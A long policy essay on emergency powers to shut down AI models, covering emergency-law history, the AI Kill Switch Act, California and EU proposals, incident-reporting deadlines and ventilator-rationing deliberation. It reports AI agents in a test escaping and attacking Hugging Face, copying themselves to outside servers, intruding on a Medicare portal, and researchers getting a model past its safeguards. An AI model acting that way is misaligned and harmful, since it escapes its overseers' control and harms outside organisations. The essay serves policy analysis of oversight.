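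*The Bound Executive* (2021) challenges the claim that checks and balances disappear in a crisis, using evidence from the pandemic in 2020, when courts and legislatures in many countries constrained their governments. This shows that such constraints can survive an emergency, but it doesn't prove that they improved decisions.

The need for speed is a reason to let an official act alone on the first night of an AI emergency. The argument that the official has better information is much weaker. A government usually knows more than its courts about a terrorist plot, but it may know very little about a misbehaving model. The Australian government, for example, learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI. An official who depends on the developer's account has no special knowledge for a court or review board to defer to.

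In *Chaos and Rules*, Oren Gross (2003) warns that when a court approves an extreme measure, it sets a precedent that later governments can use in calmer times. He would therefore keep the law strict and accept that officials may sometimes have to break it. They should do so openly, and the public should then decide whether to punish them or ratify what they did. Masao Yoshida similarly disobeyed orders when he kept pumping seawater into the Fukushima reactor, but he hid what he was doing.

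Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may whip up fear to stay above the law. Acting outside the law is also harder in an AI emergency. A police chief who breaks the law has officers to carry out the order, but an official who wants to shut off an AI model needs the developer's engineers to revoke access keys. Without a lawful order, the developer's lawyers might tell them to refuse, especially if hospitals could sue over the shut-off. Gross's approach may work better for the developer's own staff, who can stop a model first and explain themselves later.

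### Do wider powers save lives?

Emergency powers are supposed to save lives by letting governments act quickly. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this with natural disasters, because governments do not cause earthquakes or floods. Their data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with one observation per country per year and up to 1,511 in total. They counted only disasters that affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants.

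They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on two scales. One measures how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who has to consent, and which events justify it. The other measures what the government gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Their model is, in simplified form:

ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γ(emergency powers score) + controls + error

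Including the number of people affected allows a comparison between disasters of similar size. The controls include population, income, form of government and the previous year's deaths. If emergency powers save lives, γ should be negative.

For the scale of powers gained, γ was 0.807, with a standard error of 0.296. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.183, so a score one standard deviation higher, meaning the government gains more power, is associated with about 16 per cent more deaths (e^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16). The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 4 to 29 per cent. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result. Powers to seize property and censor the media had no statistically significant effect of their own, and neither did the overall ease of declaring an emergency.

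Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for expanding their power. They give the example of Rafael Trujillo, who declared martial law after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s and made his regime one of the region's longest dictatorships.

Causation could also run the other way, because countries that expect deadly disasters might give their governments more power. But Bjørnskov and Voigt found almost no correlation between the share of a country's population affected by disasters and how permissive its constitution is. Because of this, and because they controlled for the previous year's deaths, they treat their estimates as causal.

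The check is a reasonable answer to reverse causation, but it doesn't rule out a third factor. Constitutions rarely change, so the result comes mostly from comparing different countries. A badly run state might both write a sweeping emergency clause and handle floods badly. The study uses income and latitude to control for state capacity, but latitude is a crude measure of it. Declaring an emergency made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the pretext explanation, although these estimates are imprecise. The study is decent evidence that sweeping powers don't save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

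This is a reason to keep powers like suspending free speech out of an AI statute. An agency that could stop a developer's engineers from speaking to the press could more easily hide a mistaken shut-off. The official can still be given the power to halt a model, which is closer to commandeering a boat than to suspending free speech.

Governments also sometimes break the limits their constitutions set. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 (about 13 per cent) unlawful. Breaches were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies declared in response to domestic events, they were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one. Autocracies generally committed more breaches, but Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful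 emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, so even governments with good records may need monitoring when they are frightened.

### A one-year limit that has lasted since 1979

The United States shows how a limit can fail without anybody repealing it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president has to announce an emergency publicly, and it ends after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. The act does not define an emergency. Originally, both houses of Congress could end an emergency by majority vote without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that such votes were unconstitutional. The president can now veto any attempt to end an emergency, so Congress effectively needs a two-thirds majority, as *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points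 out.

The one-year sunset is still in force, but the president can renew an emergency without anyone else's approval. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981, but according to Little (2025), every president since has renewed the emergency. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records its latest renewal in November 2025. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but it continued afterward.

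The United States had 38 national emergencies in effect in February 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Eye on Emergencies* (2021). Most of them freeze the assets of particular people or restrict their finances, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. But Diamond found that Donald Trump, in the first year of his second term, issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the main sanctions law as any of his predecessors had in a whole presidency. Diamond works for an environmental law group that opposes some of these orders, and his count includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". Even so, his main example is hard to dismiss, because Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy supplies while his administration was trying to block new wind power.

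Judges have been reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists, which they often regard as a political question. They are more willing to decide whether a law permits a particular measure. The US Supreme Court struck down Donald Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 because the law he invoked did not authorize them, and it had earlier struck down Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt for the same reason. If a statute listed the measures the official may take, a court could enforce that list even if it would not rule on whether there was an emergency.

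### What two states changed after Covid

Michigan had two emergency laws when the pandemic began. A 1976 law required the legislature's consent to extend an emergency beyond 28 days, but a 1945 law had no such limit. When legislators refused to extend the emergency in the spring of 2020, the governor relied on the older law until the Michigan Supreme Court struck it down that October. People drafting an AI rule should look for older powers over public safety or cyberattacks that an official could use after the new power expired.

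Pennsylvania's governor could renew an emergency every 90 days, and the state's highest court held in 2020 that the governor could veto the legislature's vote to end one. The US Supreme Court had created the same weakness in the federal law. In 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and legislators can end one sooner without the governor's signature.

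Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits on governors' emergency powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that all these reforms were reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers. It wants states to set the rules for AI emergencies now, before anyone is tempted to abuse the powers. Its proposals include an objective trigger for declaring an emergency, perhaps based on the findings of a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The statute would also exclude the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property.

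The Cato Institute says none of these limits would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of ratification and the time limit, but it may not be true of the independent findings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack took almost three weeks, and that attack was already over. It would be safer to let the official act first and require independent findings before any renewal.

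### Features that outsiders can check

These cases suggest five features that stakeholders could write into an AI statute and check afterwards. Most of them cause little delay if the checks come after the first measure.

| Feature | A version that outsiders can check | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | A named official, while a second official chooses the measure | One telephone call, or hours if the second official can't be reached |
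| Who confirms | A board outside the agency votes within 72 hours and sees the developer's logs | None on the first night, but days if the vote has to come first |
| Permitted measures | A closed list, such as halting a model or blocking its connections | None for listed measures, possibly weeks for one that needs a new law |
| Sunset | A fixed hour, with renewal only by the board | None at the start, but staff must prepare the case for renewal during the emergency |
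| Review afterwards | A public report by a fixed date, from people who took no part in the decisions | None directly, though fear of blame may make the official hesitate |

Responses to an emergency are easier to foresee than the emergency itself, since most responses to a dangerous model involve stopping it, isolating it or warning people. Stakeholders could therefore keep the list of permitted measures short and leave the conditions for using them fairly open. The work on unlawful emergencies is a reason to be cautious about open conditions, because governments with more grounds for declaring an emergency broke the rules more often. One compromise is to give officials less time when they act on their own judgment, for example 24 hours before the board has to vote, instead of the 72 hours allowed when the published trigger has been met.

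Fear of blame is easier to reduce. The statute could protect officials from personal liability for honest mistakes. It could also require compensation for hospitals for the cost of a needless stop, much as Ackerman proposes compensating innocent people for their time in detention. Compensation can't undo a death, so the review would still have to examine whether the official should have exempted the ambulance service from the stop.

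## What can governments order an AI company to do in an emergency?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The bureau acted under a law that was not written for AI emergencies. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

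### Ninety minutes to stop, nineteen days to restart

People still disagree about whether this was an emergency. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. The worry was that attackers could do the same. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic answered that other models on the market could already do the same work, and that cybersecurity defenders do it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government never publicly named a specific threat.

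If Anthropic was right, the order was a false alarm that disrupted the company's customers for 19 days. If the company had spent hours refusing to fix a flaw that attackers could have used that night, 90 minutes was arguably generous. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the government published neither its evidence nor the criteria it applied.

The order shows that a government can act within an evening. Restarting took about 300 times as long as the notice Anthropic had received, and the terms were negotiated privately. In the letter that lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Some of these terms go well beyond repairing one flaw in Fable 5.

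The order applied to foreign nationals, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The medical exception in the duty official's rule could fail for the same reason. If the developer doesn't already know which accounts belong to hospitals, it can only shut off everyone or no one.

The Atlantic Council analysis objects mainly to the use of export controls, which normally restrict a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and do not cut off a whole class of people from a working service. The analysis recommends that the Commerce Department publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a danger must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Under this proposal, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding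 within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

Published criteria and an expiry date would have improved the June order and barely delayed it. But a government that must first show broad, ongoing harm has to wait until the harm is under way. In the official's case, the model has opened accounts on outside servers, but nobody has been hurt yet. The analysis would also require the export bureau to get a written finding from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before acting, though it describes the center, a federal testing body, as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Such a finding would be more useful as a condition for renewing an order than for issuing one.

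### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both that attack and the awkward use of export law against Fable 5.

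The bill would require the largest developers to keep a working ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
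- the model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the triggers for deaths and economic damage require anyone to have suffered harm. The others can occur well before any harm, which makes them better suited to an emergency than most of the triggers in existing laws. The Secretary could write rules requiring companies to take graduated steps when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but can give orders only after an incident has occurred. If a developer saw its model preparing to escape and did nothing, the Secretary could not order it to act until the model tried to escape.

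The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom can veto the order. A duty official would have no power to act alone. In an emergency at nine in the evening, staff would have to reach several senior officials, unless the Secretary had delegated the decision beforehand.

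An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. A company that receives one must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department must verify by audit or inspection. The bill sets no deadline in hours for any of this, only "as soon as practicable". Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their models. The maximum penalty is nearly 15 times what a company at that threshold earns from its models in a day, but the largest developers could afford it for some time.

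A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Treating silence this way is a sensible defence against paralysis, because the model stays switched off if the department cannot decide. But a company with good evidence of a false alarm might wait all five days and get no answer. Only the company may petition, so a hospital association with the same evidence could not. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

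The bill appears to set no end date for an order, which would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. The Secretary would also judge petitions against the Secretary's own decisions. The bill provides for a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. These limits are weak by the standards of most emergency constitutions, and a single added sentence could set a date on which an order lapses.

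The provision most useful to the hospitals requires the Secretary to consider, among other things, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Operating theatres might then keep their scheduling while the dangerous version was off. However, the Secretary only has to consider this requirement, and the clause on emergency orders does not repeat the provision.

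### California's narrower power

In September 2026 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, commissioned recommendations on AI safety. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to agents that tried to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting report, published in November, proposes an emergency shutdown power for the state, mandatory safety standards, and independent testing throughout a model's life, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

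California's proposal would let state officials act on a future threat, whereas the House bill's trigger depends on past events. Officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every order afterwards and update its guidance.

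"Least restrictive" is a stricter test than "proportionate". Shutting down a whole model could be proportionate even if a smaller step would also have worked, but in California the developer could challenge the shutdown by naming that smaller step. This could make a cautious official slower to act. In the case of the escaping model, the developer's two failed attempts to restrict it would be good evidence that smaller steps were not enough.

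Accounts differ on when the power applies. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reports that it applies when companies refuse to contain a system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* also includes companies that are unable to act. The developer in the official's case has telephoned for help, so it is not refusing. If legislators copied the narrower version, the power would not cover a cooperative company that had lost control of its model, which is perhaps the most likely emergency.

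Developers would also have to prove that they can shut their models down. California's existing law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, is much weaker on this. According to a California Assembly analysis of a draft from July 2025, developers only had to disclose whether they would keep this ability, whereas an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required it. Under the new proposal, companies would prepare their shutdown plans with cloud providers, and independent bodies would regularly test that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Even so, according to the report, a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable. An order to the developer would not stop those copies, which were the official's main reason for considering a shut-off.

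### Withdrawal from the European market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to take measures, up to restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market (Goryachev, 2026). This power comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

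Article 93 resembles product-safety law more than an emergency power. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale danger in the EU. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can skip this if the matter is too urgent. A fast order therefore seems legally possible, but the procedure is designed to take weeks. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would also not stop its developer from running it in California.

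| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Clock | Check | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order on Fable 5 | Not published | Commerce Department | Reportedly 90 minutes to comply | None in public | None known; lifted after 19 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred, outside structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | "As soon as practicable"; petition within 48 hours, answer within five days | The same Secretary, then a federal appeals court | None |
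| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | State officials | Immediate effect | A court, which may suspend the order | When the imminent danger has passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of the Act, or serious concern after an evaluation | European Commission | Normally ten working days to respond, less if urgent | EU courts | None fixed |
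| Atlantic Council proposal | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Commerce Department, on a testing body's finding | Committees informed within 48 hours | Congress and a published appeal process | 30 days, unless renewed on new evidence |

### Would any of them have stopped the July attack?

None of these powers could have protected Hugging Face, because a government can't order a company to stop a model that nobody has connected to the damage. The attack ended on 13 July, and neither company knew until 20 July that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

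The answers differ from 20 July onwards. The attack looks like a loss of control under the AI Kill Switch Act, since the agents pursued a goal their developer had not intended. But the bill only covers incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the bill covers systems companies offer to others, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

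The bill's definitions make the problem worse. They define red-teaming as structured testing that uses adversarial methods in a controlled environment simulating real conditions. They don't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the phrase covers tests that lack one of those features, including tests whose environment turned out not to be controlled. The department could reply that breaking into another company's servers isn't testing. That is the more natural reading, and the sponsors plainly meant to cover the attack, but a lawyer could still use the ambiguity to try to delay an order. Legislators could remove the doubt by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

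The revenue condition has a similar gap. A company qualifies if it earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If this means all of a company's large models together, OpenAI qualifies easily. If it means the particular model, no model would qualify in the year of its release, when people know least about it. The Secretary must update these definitions every year and could presumably clarify this one.

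Even if the department had won both arguments, an order on 20 July would have come a week too late for Hugging Face. It might still have been useful, because OpenAI did not halt all training and use of its main model until 25 July, and it found one more version on 29 July. A shutdown order followed by a government audit might have brought those steps forward by several days, and someone outside the company would have checked them.

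California's power would probably not have applied. State law currently defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, and the attack fell far short of that. Officials could have relied on the risk of losing human control instead, but by 20 July OpenAI was already containing its agents, so it was neither refusing nor clearly unable to act. The EU's powers began on 2 August, after the incident was over. An export-control order was available throughout, but it restricts who may use a model, so American staff could have kept running the same tests.

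The bill fits its other motivating case no better. Fable 5 had not caused a covered incident in June. Researchers had shown that users could get around its safeguards, which is a product weakness and not obviously a model pursuing its own goals. According to the announcement, the bill will deal with deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails", but on an ordinary reading of the text, the Secretary could not have acted against Fable 5. California's forward-looking trigger might have covered it if officials had believed that a catastrophic attack was imminent.

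### How soon does a government have to know?

Emergency powers are of little use if officials learn of the emergency too late. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). The November report would cut the 15 days to 48 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories have two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

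The dates below show when each deadline would have fallen for events in 2026, on the generous assumption that the rule was in force and covered the event. The last column counts from 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff looked into suspicious activity by its agents and let the test continue.

| Deadline | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Medicare portal, from 12 August | If staff had recognised the danger on 27 June |
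|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (SB 53; AI Kill Switch Act) | 4 August | 27 August | 12 July |
| 5 days (EU code, cyber breach) | 25 July | 17 August | 2 July |
| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | 15 August | 30 June |
| 48 hours (California's recommendation) | 22 July | 14 August | 29 June |
| What OpenAI did | Told the public on 21 July | Emailed the agency on 10 September | Did not stop the test |

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident before any of these deadlines would have passed, except the 24-hour rule for imminent threats. In the Medicare portal incident, a deadline would have informed only the regulator receiving the report, two to four weeks earlier than it actually learned. Reporting to California's government does not inform Australia's, and none of these deadlines by itself gets a warning to the organisation whose files the agent read.

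The last column shows that under any of the three shorter deadlines, a regulator would have received a report before the agents got out on 8 July, while a 15-day report could have arrived in the middle of the attack. But the deadline starts to run only when the company recognises an incident, and the staff did not recognise one on 27 June. A short deadline may even give a company a reason to delay recognising an incident. American nuclear regulators had the same problem until 2011, when they added a separate time limit for classifying an event. AI laws could do the same, for example by requiring a developer to decide within a day of a serious alert whether it is reportable.

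They would also need a clearer list of which incidents companies must report. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. The November report would extend disclosure to events such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Europe has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare intrusion. The institute thinks legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason, and wants officials to interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose.

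### Can the power be trusted to anyone?

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation". He thinks people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and governments should rely mostly on existing law and on remedies for harm that has already happened. A shutdown power is hard to reconcile with this view even if the government never uses it. A company that can lose its main product in 90 minutes has a strong reason to seek officials' approval before releasing anything, so the emergency power works like a licensing requirement that no legislature has voted for.

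Emergency powers would be very useful to officials who wanted to pressure an AI company, and the Fable 5 settlement makes that concern hard to dismiss. Anthropic regained its product after agreeing to coordinate with the government on future models, and the public has never seen the reasoning. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk that March. None of this proves that the order was a pretext.

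One reply is that remedies after the fact don't work for irreversible harm. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its testing practices, but even if he wins, a judgment can't retrieve stolen weights. Another reply is that the government already has this power. It shut off Fable 5 without a shutdown law, so rejecting such a law would leave companies exposed to an older one with fewer conditions. A statute with published triggers would be an improvement even for people who dislike the power.

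The second reply is incomplete, though, because nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act prevents the Commerce Department from using export controls again. An administration could go back to the old law to avoid the new conditions, much as Michigan's governor did with a 1945 statute during Covid. According to the Atlantic Council analysis, a statute can't stop a future government from acting differently, but it may at least give courts a standard to enforce. It would be better to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a model already in public use, with a narrow exception for actual exports.

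The House bill falls well short of the limits that the Cato Institute proposes. It lets the Secretary decide whether an incident has occurred, without the objective trigger that Cato wants, and its orders do not lapse after 14 days or any other period if legislators fail to ratify them. The bill does better on the measures it lists, since stopping a model is far milder than commandeering a company's property, but these are only examples of what an order "may include".

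Under Cato's time limit, an emergency order could lapse while the legislature is away. California's report came out in mid-November, when the legislature was not due back until 7 December. Unless the governor had called a special session, an order issued on 16 November would have lapsed on the 30th without a vote, and a dangerous model would have returned to service. Ackerman's schedule allows for this by giving an absent legislature extra time. A standing review board that can meet within 72 hours seems a better first check, with legislators voting only if the order lasts for weeks.

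Supporters of the bill also make a commercial argument. The president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, claims that developers who can reliably stop their agents will be able to sell in riskier markets. This is plausible for hospitals, which might prefer a supplier with a tested fallback. It is a reason to require companies to have the switch, but it has little bearing on who in government should be allowed to press it.

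### What is law in December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee; expires with this Congress on 3 January unless it passes |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| California's shutdown recommendations | Not binding; legislators can introduce bills from 7 December |
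| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force since 2 August 2026 |

Lieu wants his bill to pass before this Congress ends. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and their party will control both chambers in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in kill switches but expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves. He signed a voluntary accord with AI executives in September.

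The FRONTIER Act deals with transparency, audits and incident reports, and would not settle who may shut a model down. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties in those areas, which could have blocked California's 48-hour deadline. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, now proposes to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes. They also describe a new AI caucus in the House, which plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction. The caucus could inform Congress quickly but has no power to issue orders.

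California may act before Congress. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Until he or Congress succeeds, an American official who gets an emergency call from a developer has no law designed for shutting down an AI model. The official can ask the company to stop its model, or try to find someone at the Commerce Department willing to use export controls again.

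## Does deciding in advance keep what deliberation was for?

Suppose a legislature gives the duty official the power to order a shutdown, and stakeholders spend a year debating the rule for using it. When the developer calls at nine in the evening, the official can act within the hour. But the patients in the three hospitals still have no say that night. Whether they have lost anything depends on how much of the conflict stakeholders could settle in advance.

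Advocates of deliberation have reason to think that an official who decides in advance gains speed but loses most of what deliberation was supposed to provide. Dobbe and colleagues quote research on participatory design which found that "values emerge, whether you look for them or not". On this view, people discover what matters to them by living with a system, so designers can't write it all down beforehand. They also criticise formal designs that try to fix both the content and the procedure of a decision at the outset. They are discussing AI systems, but the criticism also applies to emergency rules. A rule written a year ahead settles conflicts its drafters have not seen, for people nobody consulted, such as a patient admitted on the afternoon of the emergency. When the rule is applied that night, a nurse who thinks it is wrong has nobody to tell.

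Canadian town halls on who should get intensive care in an influenza pandemic offer some support for this. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* reports that participants struggled to rank their values once they were given a scenario. One was surprised by "how completely confused I am now". So the principles people state in the abstract may be a poor guide to what they would think about a real case. But these participants discovered their difficulty by discussing an invented case in a meeting, which suggests that organisers can expose some conflicts before an emergency.

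### Fifteen forums about ventilators

In a severe pandemic, hospitals may not have enough ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients, for everyone who needs one. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes how 324 people in Maryland deliberated over who should get one. They met in 15 half-day forums between May 2012 and May 2014. The general public met in eight forums and health and disaster workers met separately in seven, so that perceptions of expertise would not sway the discussion.

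Participants received a background paper in advance and sat in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator. They discussed six principles for choosing between patients, and then whether doctors should ever take a ventilator from one patient who needs it to save another. Each group put questions to a panel of experts. The organisers had told the experts to stick to facts. Participants filled in a survey before and after. The table shows their views on the six principles.

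| Principle | Should often or always count | Should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| Likely to live longest after recovery | 56.3% | 37.6% |
| Of particular value to others in the pandemic | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Has lived through fewer stages of life | 29.5% | 3.2% |
| First come, first served | 21.1% | 9.5% |
| Lottery | 4.2% | 1.4% |

After the discussion, 63 per cent thought doctors should sometimes move a ventilator from one patient to another, but more than 40 per cent of the lay participants were opposed or unsure. About half of those who answered this question both before and after had changed their minds, so an opinion poll taken before the discussion would have been a poor basis for the rule. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) explains that many people at first found moving a ventilator morally unacceptable, then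 recognised that it would probably save more lives.

The averages obscure differences by race. Compared with white participants, Black participants had about a third of the odds of wanting doctors to favour patients with more years to live, and more than twice the odds of preferring first come, first served. Lay participants worried that rationing would reproduce existing inequalities, and people who expect doctors to misjudge them may well prefer a queue. The sample was not random, and the organisers provided materials only in English.

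The unease about taking a ventilator away matters for AI because shutting off a model that hospitals already use is like removing a ventilator, whereas blocking a model's release is like never providing one. Stakeholders who agree on when to block a release may still disagree about when to shut a model off, so drafters should ask them about each decision separately.

### What Maryland did with the answers

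The project team published its rationing framework in August 2017 as *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017). According to Elson and colleagues, the framework left out value to others, although nearly half of the participants wanted it to count often or always. The drafters overrode the survey on this point because bioethicists generally oppose giving frontline workers priority for treatment. They overrode it again when they replaced long-term survival with the chance of living another year, because participants themselves had worried about penalising people whose lives racism and poor care had already shortened.

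The state never adopted the framework. In March 2020, four hospital systems, later joined by a fifth, began turning it into a working plan. The governor could have ordered every hospital to follow the plan if rationing became necessary, which would also have protected doctors who complied from lawsuits and prosecution. He put off the order until the need arose. Forum participants had stressed that everyone should know the rules ahead of time, but the hospital systems asked an ethics network not to share their draft because they feared that different versions would circulate. At a small hospital on the Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy had to search for guidance on what to do if equipment ran out. Disability groups were able to speak to the people who wrote the plan only because the ethics network arranged a meeting.

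Maryland added beds and ventilators and did not have to ration them that spring. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network later produced its own version, *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), which builds on the 2017 framework and the hospitals' plan.

### New York's guidelines in 2020

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law issued draft guidelines for allocating ventilators in 2007, held 13 focus groups in 2011 and invited comments online (Han and Koch, 2020, *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*). The final version, *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), gave priority to patients likely to survive the immediate illness. Doctors would score how badly six organ systems were failing and repeat the score after 48 and 120 hours. A patient who had not improved enough could lose the ventilator.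 A triage officer or committee would decide, so that the patient's own doctor did not have to.

Many comments concerned people who depend on a ventilator all the time. The guidelines did not apply to these people unless they went to an acute-care hospital, where they would be treated like any other patient. The task force knew this might deter them from seeking care. Not Dead Yet, a disability rights group, published an account by one of them, a woman who uses a ventilator for 22 or 23 hours a day. In 2020 she worried that if she went to hospital for any reason, staff might give her ventilator to somebody else. The task force had foreseen this conflict years earlier and decided against the people most at risk. Those people needed more power over the drafting, since better foresight would not have helped them.

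In March 2020 the mayor of New York City warned that public hospitals could run short of ventilators within about a week. The 2015 guidelines had followed years of public consultation, but Gotham Gazette's *As They Issue Dire Shortage Warnings, Neither State Nor City Has Plan* reported that the state health department did not regard them as binding policy. When an interviewer asked Governor Andrew Cuomo how hospitals would choose between patients, he left the choice to doctors, replying that "it should be a medical decision".

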